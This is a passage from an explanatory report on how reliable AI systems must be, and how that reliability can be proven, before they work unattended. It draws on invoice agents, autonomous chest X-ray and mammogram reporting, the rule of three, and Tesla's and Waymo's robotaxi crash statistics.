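Conditions inside the boundary can also change. Nash and colleagues warn that a medical system can get worse when a hospital buys new scanners, treats a different mix of patients or changes its diagnostic criteria. Vara, a Berlin company, designed its product with this problem in mind. In 2026 it received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains that the clearance covers only organised screening programmes, where Vara says about 97% of images are normal, and excludes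 patients with symptoms.

A separate monitoring system tracks the equipment, cancer detection and the rate at which women return for further tests. Vara says the system returns a clinic to full radiologist reading when any of these signals leaves its set limits. The operating domain can therefore shrink automatically, but signals like cancer detection take time to build up, so some women may already have received a wrong result. Vara's main published study, of 463,094 women, tested AI that assisted radiologists, so it is strong evidence about that use but much weaker evidence about the one Vara can now sell.

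### Handing off uncertain cases

Within its operating domain, a system can decline a case or pass it to a person when its confidence is low. This can catch difficult cases that look ordinary, which the domain's boundary may miss because people have to describe it in advance. The method works only if the confidence scores help predict whether the system will be correct.

In the earlier example, the agent would get 100 of the 1,000 invoices wrong, but it could keep only the 600 it is most confident about. With good confidence scores, it might keep only 6 of the failures, which would make it 99% reliable on the invoices it keeps. If the scores are unrelated to whether it is right, the 600 are in effect a random selection containing 60 failures. The agent is then still 90% reliable, and the company has given up 40% of the unattended work without any gain in reliability.

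In the next table, a correct payment is worth $20, a mistake costs $50, and a review that catches every mistake costs $4.

| What the company does | Value of 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|
| Leaves all of them unattended | $13,000 |
| Reviews all of them | $14,000 |
| Reviews the 400 least confident, with good scores | $16,100 |
| Reviews the 400 least confident, with useless scores | $13,400 |

Handing off saves $2,100 compared with full review if the scores are good and costs $600 more if they are useless. If the agent's confidence were also well calibrated, the company wouldn't have to choose the number 400. It could review every invoice with a confidence below 92%, the point at which a review costs as much as the mistakes it prevents.

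The good scores in this example don't have to be extraordinary. The agent keeps 594 of its 900 successes and hands off 94 of its 100 failures. Even if it gave only two confidence ratings, "keep" and "hand off", its discrimination would be 0.80. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in the Princeton test, scored well below that on GAIA, at 0.57, so it would have been a poor candidate for this arrangement.

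Handing off invoices also changes the reviewer's job. The 400 invoices contain 94 failures, so nearly one in four is wrong instead of one in ten. Nash and colleagues expect a similar effect in radiology, where the remaining images would be harder on average and more tiring to read, and radiologists who rarely saw a normal image might lose their sense of what normal looks like. No one reviews the six failures the agent kept, which are the ones it was most confident about.

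### Limiting what the system may do

Limits on actions work mainly by reducing the damage from each failure. If the company caps the agent's payments at $50, a mistake that used to cost $20,000 now costs about $50, and the required reliability falls from 99.9% to 71%. The agent may make just as many mistakes. The company gives up breadth because someone else has to make the larger payments.

Other limits of this kind let an agent draft an email but not send it, or archive a file but not delete it. The software that carries out the action has to enforce the limit. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, the agent can misread or ignore it, so it is no more reliable than the agent.

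Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, found such limits across banks, utilities and manufacturers. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate grid-planning simulations, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most public information about these deployments comes from the companies or their suppliers. This information is poor evidence of how well the agents work, though it is good evidence of where companies set the limits.

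Restricting an agent's authority doesn't require scripting every step. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people but lets its agents choose how to work through a problem. One of its staff told Lorica that overly scripted agents can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee. A limit on authority lowers L, but a tight script can lower p, so an owner who uses both may gain less than expected.

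### Checking and retrying

When a person or a program can recognise a right answer, a system can keep trying until it produces one. System B, which is right on 60% of tries, gets at least one of three tries right 94% of the time, and at least one of eight right 99.9% of the time. Without a way to recognise the right answer, the system has to pick one of its attempts blindly and is still right only 60% of the time.

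Most checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones, and the system delivers the first answer the checker accepts. The share of delivered answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 60% and a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten, 94% of delivered answers are correct. The formula doesn't include the number of tries, so more tries make the system more likely to deliver an answer but don't make the delivered answers more reliable. To reach 99.9% with the same p, the checker can accept only about one wrong answer in 670. Once f is small, each tenfold cut in f adds about one nine of reliability.

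Taking a vote among the tries is a weak form of checking. If three independent answers to a yes-or-no question are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each answer is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the result worse.

Retrying also works only when failures happen by chance, so it doesn't help System A, which fails the same 40 tasks every time. Real agents fall between A and B, so they gain less from retrying than B does, as the best agent's three runs on *CoworkerBench* showed.

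Mathematics and code benefit most because their checkers are strict and easy to run, and a rejected attempt harms nobody. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so its f is close to zero. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the mathematician intended.

Programmers can test a model's code in seconds or minutes and throw away whatever fails. Passing doesn't prove that code is correct, since tests cover only some of what a program might do. Tests can also reject correct code, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, and that wastes attempts. Still, code that passes is much more likely to be right than the model's average attempt.

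Few other kinds of work have a comparable check. To check whether the company owes the money on an invoice, someone has to find the order and the delivery note, which is most of the original job. Some mistakes, like the television station's email to its advertiser, take effect before anyone checks them. Retrying therefore makes a system reliable only on those of its tasks that are much easier to check than to do and can be checked before the result takes effect.

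### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, combines several of these limits. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, its operating domain is chest X-rays of adults, and the only report it can issue without a radiologist reading the study is "normal". It issues that report when it finds no abnormalities with high confidence, and it sends all other studies to radiologists.

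Oxipit's ChestLink launched in 2022 with a Class IIb CE mark, the European certificate that allows its sale, and was the first product to receive one for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on past X-rays and reports, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate what share of the normal X-rays it can identify with high certainty. Oxipit expects it to automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting.

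An independent test in Denmark found a much smaller share. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Specialist chest radiologists decided which images were abnormal.

| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as normal by the AI | 10 | 120 | 130 |
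| Left for a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The tool caught 99.1% of the abnormal images, a measure called sensitivity. But only its "normal" reports take effect unattended, and 10 of those 130 reports were wrong, so they were 92.3% reliable. Only one of the ten images had a critical abnormality, so if only critical misses count as failures, the reports were 99.2% reliable.

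The hospitals' own radiology reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones, so the tool was far more sensitive than ordinary practice. Some of the radiologists' "misses" may be minor or long-standing findings they saw no reason to mention. The tool achieved this sensitivity by clearing very few images. It correctly cleared 28% of the normal images, or 7.8% of all images, and left more than nine-tenths of the work to radiologists.

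A second Danish study, the one in which a radiologist graded the misses, shows how the share of unremarkable images cleared changes with the threshold. It used a different setup, with a commercial tool adapted for the purpose and images from 1,961 patients. The tool cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable images at the strictest setting and 52.7% when the researchers allowed it to miss up to 2% of the 1,231 remarkable ones, or about 25 patients. The tool still made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports at these settings, but each additional image it cleared carried a higher risk of error.

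The choice of patients matters at least as much as the threshold. In the first Danish study, 72% of the images were abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 1% and 20% are typically abnormal in screening. If the same software performed equally well on 1,000 images of which 100 were abnormal, it would clear about 252 normal images and miss one abnormal image. Its "normal" reports would then be correct 99.6% of the time instead of 92.3%. Results from a healthier population fit this. In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and missed no critical findings, according to Oxipit (2022).

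A rarer disease can also make a poor system look reliable. Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such tools, including one from India with just over a million X-rays. The system in that study marked 99.8% of them as normal, and 99.9% of those results were right. But it missed a third of the abnormal images, which made up only 0.3% of the total. A system that marked every image as normal would have been right 99.7% of the time. In screening, an owner therefore has to compare the number of patients the system misses with the number a radiologist would miss, rather than rely on the success rate alone.

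Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice and that regulation is often the obstacle. But only two of the 11 studies followed patients as they came in, and Vasilev led the larger one. Plesner wants a trial in live use before hospitals adopt the approach widely. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Vasilev and colleagues also blame regulatory barriers for the shortage of live trials.

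Systems that attempt more of the radiologist's job still work under supervision. *CXR-LLaVA* tested an older model that writes complete chest X-ray reports. Radiologists found 72.7% of the model's reports acceptable with at most minor changes, compared with 84.0% of the original human reports. Aidoc's First Read, a newer product, also drafts full reports, and a radiologist gives final approval (Hall, 2026).

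ChestLink's certificate hasn't made unattended use routine. Sectra, a Swedish medical-imaging company that bought Oxipit in 2026, sells ChestLink in Europe and is still seeking approval elsewhere (Sectra, 2026). Its product page recommends the unattended version for hospitals that already run a semi-autonomous one. A Norwegian hospital trust announced a pilot in June 2025, and Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands uses ChestLink. But a hospital can use the software without letting it sign reports alone, and Oxipit's client guide still describes its AI as decision support, with radiologists keeping final responsibility.

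In the United Kingdom, unattended AI reporting in radiology is illegal, however accurate it is. Nash and colleagues explain that the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for a missed cancer. Public opinion may be another obstacle. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously.

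Nash and colleagues also point out that unattended use rules out the usual audit, in which hospitals look for mistakes by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's, because there is no first reading to compare. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images the software has cleared. Waiting for complaints wouldn't be enough, because hospitals report few medical device errors.

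## What it takes to prove a system reliable

If a use requires 99.9% reliability, checking that a system meets that standard takes its owner much longer than checking that it can do the task at all. One correct payment shows that an agent can pay an invoice, but a few hundred in a row aren't enough to distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 payments from one that never fails.

### The rule of three

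Suppose a system fails with probability f on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. A tester who sees n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

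f ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs 100 trials without a failure knows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. It takes 300 clean trials to show 99% reliability, 3,000 to show 99.9% and 30,000 to show 99.99%, so each additional nine requires ten times as many trials.

A system that barely meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test. An agent with exactly 99.9% reliability has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one with 99.99% reliability has only a 74% chance. The tester can allow for one failure by planning about 4,700 trials, or two by planning about 6,300.

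Proof therefore takes longer when mistakes cost more. In the invoice example, to justify dropping the reviewer, the company needs 36 payments without a mistake if a mistake costs $50 (which requires 92% reliability) and 15,000 if it costs $20,000 (99.98%). At 1,000 payments a day, the second test takes 15 days and costs $60,000 in reviews at $4 each, although the agent may have been good enough from the first day. If a program could grade the results, the company might run all 15,000 trials in an afternoon.

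### RAND's calculation for cars

Cars have to collect their trials on the road. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no more deadly. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

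That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur.

| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the car is 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

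The second row depends on how many failures a tester has to see. Estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Showing that a car is only 5% better than people would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes during the test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

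Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had made similar arguments in aerospace almost 25 years earlier, as Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them, but the miles needed for proof can still accumulate after release. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 220 million miles without a driver at the wheel, according to Smart Cities Dive, many of them in a service already open to the public. After release, fleet growth limits how fast the evidence improves. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every six months, showing each further nine of reliability takes about 20 months, even if the software needs no more work.

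### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On July 22, 2026, Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Human drivers, by comparison, have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeway, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by an American insurers' institute.

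At that rate, 380,000 miles would bring 1.5 crashes on average, and about one ordinary driver in five (e^(−1.54), or 21%) would cover that distance without a crash. By the rule of three, Tesla's record shows only that its cars' crash rate is below 7.9 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 crash-free miles to show that its cars crash less often than people do.

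Even this assumes that "notable" incident means a police-reported crash. If "notable" covers only worse events, Tesla's claim means much less, as the human rates from Teoh and colleagues show.

| If "notable" means | Human rate per million miles | Chance that an ordinary driver has none in 380,000 miles | Clean miles needed to match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police-reported crash | 4.06 | 21% | 740,000 |
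| A crash with a nonfatal injury | 1.49 | 57% | 2 million |
| A fatal crash | 0.022 | 99% | 136 million |

Elluswamy added that any reported incidents involved others hitting Tesla's cars while they were stationary. The human rate includes such crashes, because the police data also cover drivers hit at red lights. Leaving these crashes out of Tesla's count makes its record look better than it is.

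Counting every report that companies file with the government can make automated vehicles look worse in comparison with human drivers, because the reports include minor crashes that few drivers would report to the police. Fortune (2026) described five crashes of Tesla robotaxis in Austin, including one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of the incidents involving highly automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024.

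Even with a larger sample, the result depends on which incidents are counted. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile about six weeks after the July claim, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) counts 24 driverless incidents in nearly 2 million miles through September. If all 24 belong in the comparison, Tesla's rate is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate. If only 22% do, it is about 2.6, a third below the human rate. The government narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025, so the share that belongs is probably higher than 22%, but nobody can determine it from the totals.

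Tesla's incident rate per driverless mile probably fell after July, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Its announcements imply roughly half a million driverless miles by the end of July. There were nine incidents over that distance and 15 over the next million and a half miles. Motorhead also reports a decline in safety, because incidents rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but those monthly counts don't account for the growth in mileage.

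In December, Tesla reported 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Supervised miles can't simply be added to unsupervised miles, since a safety monitor may have prevented some crashes.

### When clean trials count for less

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent test of the same system under the same conditions, but real trials often come in groups. Suppose 3,000 clean invoices came from 30 suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent gets either all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. The company then has 30 independent trials instead of 3,000. It can say that the agent fails on fewer than about 10% of suppliers, which is one nine of reliability instead of three.

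Miles have the same problem, because driving one route a thousand times shows little about how a car will perform on other routes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* therefore treats each mile as a trial but allows for an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. Adding cars doesn't fully solve the problem if they all run the same software.

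New conditions can also change the failure rate. It varies by city even for human drivers, who have 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix, according to data from Teoh and colleagues. Tesla had expanded its service to Orlando and Tampa, two of its six cities, only the day before it made its July claim, so few of the 380,000 miles are likely to have come from either.

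Reliability is hardest to prove when developers keep updating the system while they test it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version. Under a strict reading of that rule, every update resets n to zero. A company that needs 15 days of error-free payments would never finish its test if its supplier changed the model every two weeks.

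New hardware raises the same difficulty. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The crash rate can't be calculated without the Cybercab's mileage, and it is unclear how far the crash-free miles of Tesla's earlier robotaxis apply to the new vehicle.

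Engineers can give partial weight to evidence from earlier versions of a system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats the failure rates before and after a major change as two related unknowns, so miles driven before the change still provide some evidence if the assessor has reason to think the new version is similar. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) instead fits a trend to how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of testing and updates. But one update can be worse than the last even when the trend is good, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* still calls for some road testing of each version.

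Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an agent is either good, failing once in 100,000 payments, or bad, failing once in 1,000. If the tester initially thinks these equally likely, he needs about 3,000 payments without a failure to be 95% sure that the agent is good. If the agent's design and earlier tests have already made him 90% sure, he needs about 750.

Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version of this method to avoid optimistic assumptions, and it could reduce the miles a car needs to drive to a feasible number. That reduction is valid only if the 90% confidence is justified. Such confidence is harder to justify for software that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can inspect its design as an engineer would inspect a valve.

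### Counting minor events

When severe failures are too rare to count, testers can count minor ones instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For crashes, the equivalent figure is 1.6 million miles. Using crashes as a proxy for deaths assumes that the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for the new system as for human drivers.

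Waymo's record is a partial test of this. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Someone who assumed the human ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes would have correctly predicted a large fall in serious crashes, but would have expected more than three times as many as occurred. The size of that error is uncertain because the published figures imply only about three serious crashes. The assumption erred on the safe side here, but it would predict too few serious crashes for software that rarely bumped into anything and sometimes failed at high speed.

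Minor incidents are a less direct measure of harm. The incidents that Teoh and colleagues studied included many slight contacts, and the share serious enough for a possible police report was 18% for Waymo and 35% for Cruise, a former competitor. If the two companies had reported equal numbers of incidents, Cruise would have had about twice as many crashes that serious. Differences in where they drove may explain part of this gap.

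Near misses are even more common. Researchers often measure them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers agree on a danger threshold only at very low values. It considers such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for calculating how often crashes will happen.

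Hard braking has a similar use. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) validates it as an indicator of crash risk on particular stretches of road. The indicator can help a city decide which junction to repair first, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate a car's chance of killing someone from its number of hard stops. A developer could also make its software brake more gently and reduce its count of hard stops without preventing any crashes.

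The invoice agent's harmless errors, such as wrong reference numbers, would be a comparable proxy. They help predict payments to the wrong account only if both kinds of error have the same cause.

### Simulation

A simulator can present dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose another car cuts in at close range once every 10,000 miles. If the software handles 1,500 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three puts its crash rate below one in 500 cut-ins, or one such crash per 5 million miles. Showing this on the road would take 15 million miles without such a crash.

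The calculation depends on simulated drivers reacting as real ones do and on knowing how often cut-ins happen, neither of which the simulator can establish. If cut-ins actually happen once every 1,000 miles, the software could be crashing ten times as often as the tester thinks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines how the match between the data and real driving affects such calculations. The 1,500 runs also provide no evidence about situations nobody thought to simulate.

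Testing a system on recorded real cases avoids guessing how common each kind of case is. Oxipit does this when it runs its software on a hospital's past X-rays. This method assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and it works less well for a car or an agent whose actions change what happens next. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording doesn't show how the other drivers would respond.

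### Releasing in stages

An owner can also collect the evidence during use, starting with few cases and expanding after each stage without failures. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the next n trials should bring no more than about three failures on average. If the next stage has 10n trials instead, the limit is about 30. Doubling the total number of trials at each stage therefore keeps the limit at about three failures per stage, provided the new cases resemble the old ones and the owner notices the failures.

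Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programmes of this kind, in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators revise as results come in. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that with wider use, the cars would drive more miles and improve faster. But this means that passengers and other road users take part in the test before anyone can show that the cars are safe.

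The first stage is usually supervised. Tesla, for example, put safety monitors in its robotaxis in June 2025 and began removing them in January 2026. The owner mostly learns how often a person stepped in, and then has to judge what would have happened otherwise. A cautious monitor may take over many times when the car would have stopped by itself, which makes the software look worse than it is. A monitor who takes over too late will also make it look worse, by letting crashes happen that the software alone might have avoided, though only by luck.

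Once the system works unattended, the owner can keep checking a random sample of its output, as Nash and colleagues suggest for X-rays. But a small sample is slow to reveal a drop in reliability. If the company checks 10 of its 1,000 daily payments and an update lowers the agent's reliability from 99.99% to 99.9%, the first bad payment will turn up in the sample after about 100 days on average, by which time the agent will have made about 100 mistakes.

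## Self-driving cars: which limit came first

Self-driving cars have a longer record than AI agents, so they are a better test of which trend held back unattended use. Google began its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. Within two years the cars could do most ordinary driving, but the public could not ride in one with nobody at the wheel until 2020. In November 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways for the second time that year.

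### From ten routes to a public service

Google's first goal was to drive ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without the person at the wheel taking over. The routes included freeways, bridges, mountain roads and city streets, and the cars had completed all ten by autumn 2010. The goal in effect measured pass@k, because the team could repeat a route until a run succeeded, so meeting it was strong evidence of breadth but weak evidence of reliability.

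| Date | Milestone | What still limited the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ten 100-mile routes without a takeover | A person at the wheel on every run |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin | A single trip |
| 2017 | Tests near Phoenix with an empty driver's seat | No public service |
| 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public | Part of the Phoenix area only |
| 2022–2023 | San Francisco, then Los Angeles | No freeways |
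| November 2025 | Freeway rides in California and Arizona | Roadworks, floods and snow |

Growth was slow at first. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to the company figures that Teoh and colleagues used.

Freeways were among the last roads on which Waymo carried the public without a driver, even though Google's cars could handle them before most other roads. A car needs fewer skills on a freeway, which has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. But it must be more reliable, because a mistake at 65 mph does more harm and the car can't safely stop in its lane when its software can't interpret a situation.

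Waymo also had permission to use freeways about 20 months before ordinary riders could take its cars there. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis, gave its approval in March 2024. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared by driving millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads to collect enough examples of crashes, system failures and moves between freeways and surface streets. It also agreed on procedures with the highway patrol.

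The gap between the first demonstrations and public service was roughly 3.4 nines, if the cars of 2010 needed help once every 100 miles and had to match human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles on non-freeway roads. If Waymo closed that gap by 2020, each nine took about three years, somewhat slower than Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla. The true gap was probably smaller, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash.

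### Starting narrow and starting broad

Engineers sort driving software into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 4, the car drives without human supervision as long as it stays within its operating domain.

Waymo aimed at Level 4 from the start, in areas small enough to map in detail, and then added more areas. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

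Tesla offered breadth first. In October 2020 it began letting selected customers use its Full Self-Driving software on city streets, and by late 2022 anyone in North America who had bought the package could use it. The cars use cameras and a neural network that turns the images directly into steering commands. They can attempt most public roads, but the customer has to supervise and is legally responsible. Tesla then opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026.

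In its August 2026 post, Waymo described improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". It argued that people and simulators "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. For example, if a driver slows down before a confusing junction, the company never finds out what the software would have done. On this view, a system can look nearly finished after billions of supervised miles and still have many undiscovered failures.

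Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried systems that go straight from sensors to steering and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, and Axios considers the debate unsettled.

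Tesla's supporters reply that software able to drive anywhere under supervision needs no city-by-city preparation. They argue that once it is reliable enough in one city, it should soon be reliable enough in the rest, and Tesla would quickly overtake Waymo. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* found no clear evidence that this was happening. Tesla had reported only 380,000 driverless miles the month before, fewer than Waymo drives in a day.

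Tesla's mileage has since grown fast. In the week ending October 18, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor, while Waymo had averaged about 406,000 a week there between April and June. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that it "was never a real contest." *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that the comparison set Tesla's best week ever against a four-month-old average and covered only one city. Nationwide, Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla.

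By early December, Tesla's Robotaxi fleet was driving about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%*, 2026).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Public driverless rides since | 2020 | 2026 |
| Areas served | 13 to 15 metropolitan areas (November 2026) | 6 cities (July 2026) |
| Cars | About 3,900 recalled in spring 2026 | Over 1,000 Cybercabs registered in Texas, plus Model Ys (December 2026) |
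| Miles per week | 3.9 million driverless (April to June 2026) | 558,000 driverless (mid-October 2026), about 1.6 million in all (early December) |
| Total miles | 271.3 million driverless (to June 2026) | 10 million autonomous (early December 2026) |

Tesla did not say whether its 10 million miles included supervised ones, but the figures suggest that few were supervised. The driverless cars had driven nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. If weekly mileage grew at a steady rate from mid-October, they covered another 7 to 8 million in October and November, which would bring driverless miles alone to about 10 million.

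Growth this fast shows that a driver-assistance system can become a driverless one. Waymo's claim, however, was that this can't be done safely, and Tesla's crash record is still too short to settle that. Tesla has also had to narrow its operating domain, much as Waymo did. Its customers can use the supervised software on almost any road in the country, but its service area in Austin was about 272 square miles early in 2026. The area grew to 443 square miles in November and 689 in December, though enthusiasts have found that cars don't accept trips everywhere inside it.

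In June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported a ranking that placed three Chinese companies closer to Waymo than either Tesla or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo compares the crashes it reports to the federal government with police data on human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and counts every crash regardless of fault. It raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes, assuming that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often busier and more dangerous than average.

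Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. The difference amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, the 82% reduction in Waymo's headline. The benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record by another method. They took the government's crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes with a person driving. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they included doubtful cases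 in the count.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same areas and years, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For injury crashes it was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

The two analyses agree less closely than they seem to, because both the Waymo rate and the human rate are about two and a half times as high in Waymo's analysis as in that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out minor complaints that people probably wouldn't report. The human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Much of that gap probably comes from the weighting towards busy streets.

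Without the weighting, Waymo's own figure of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the national institute's overall human rate of 1.49. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it uses the company's broader definition for its cars and the narrower one for people. Waymo's safety advantage therefore holds with or without the weighting, though its exact size depends on the method.

Both comparisons have gaps. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also notes that about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Teoh and colleagues allowed for this by leaving out Waymo crashes that people wouldn't have reported either, but they had to judge this from descriptions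 that were often sketchy. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* points out that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But nobody knows what share of the miles each group drove at night, and taxis presumably do more night driving than commuters.

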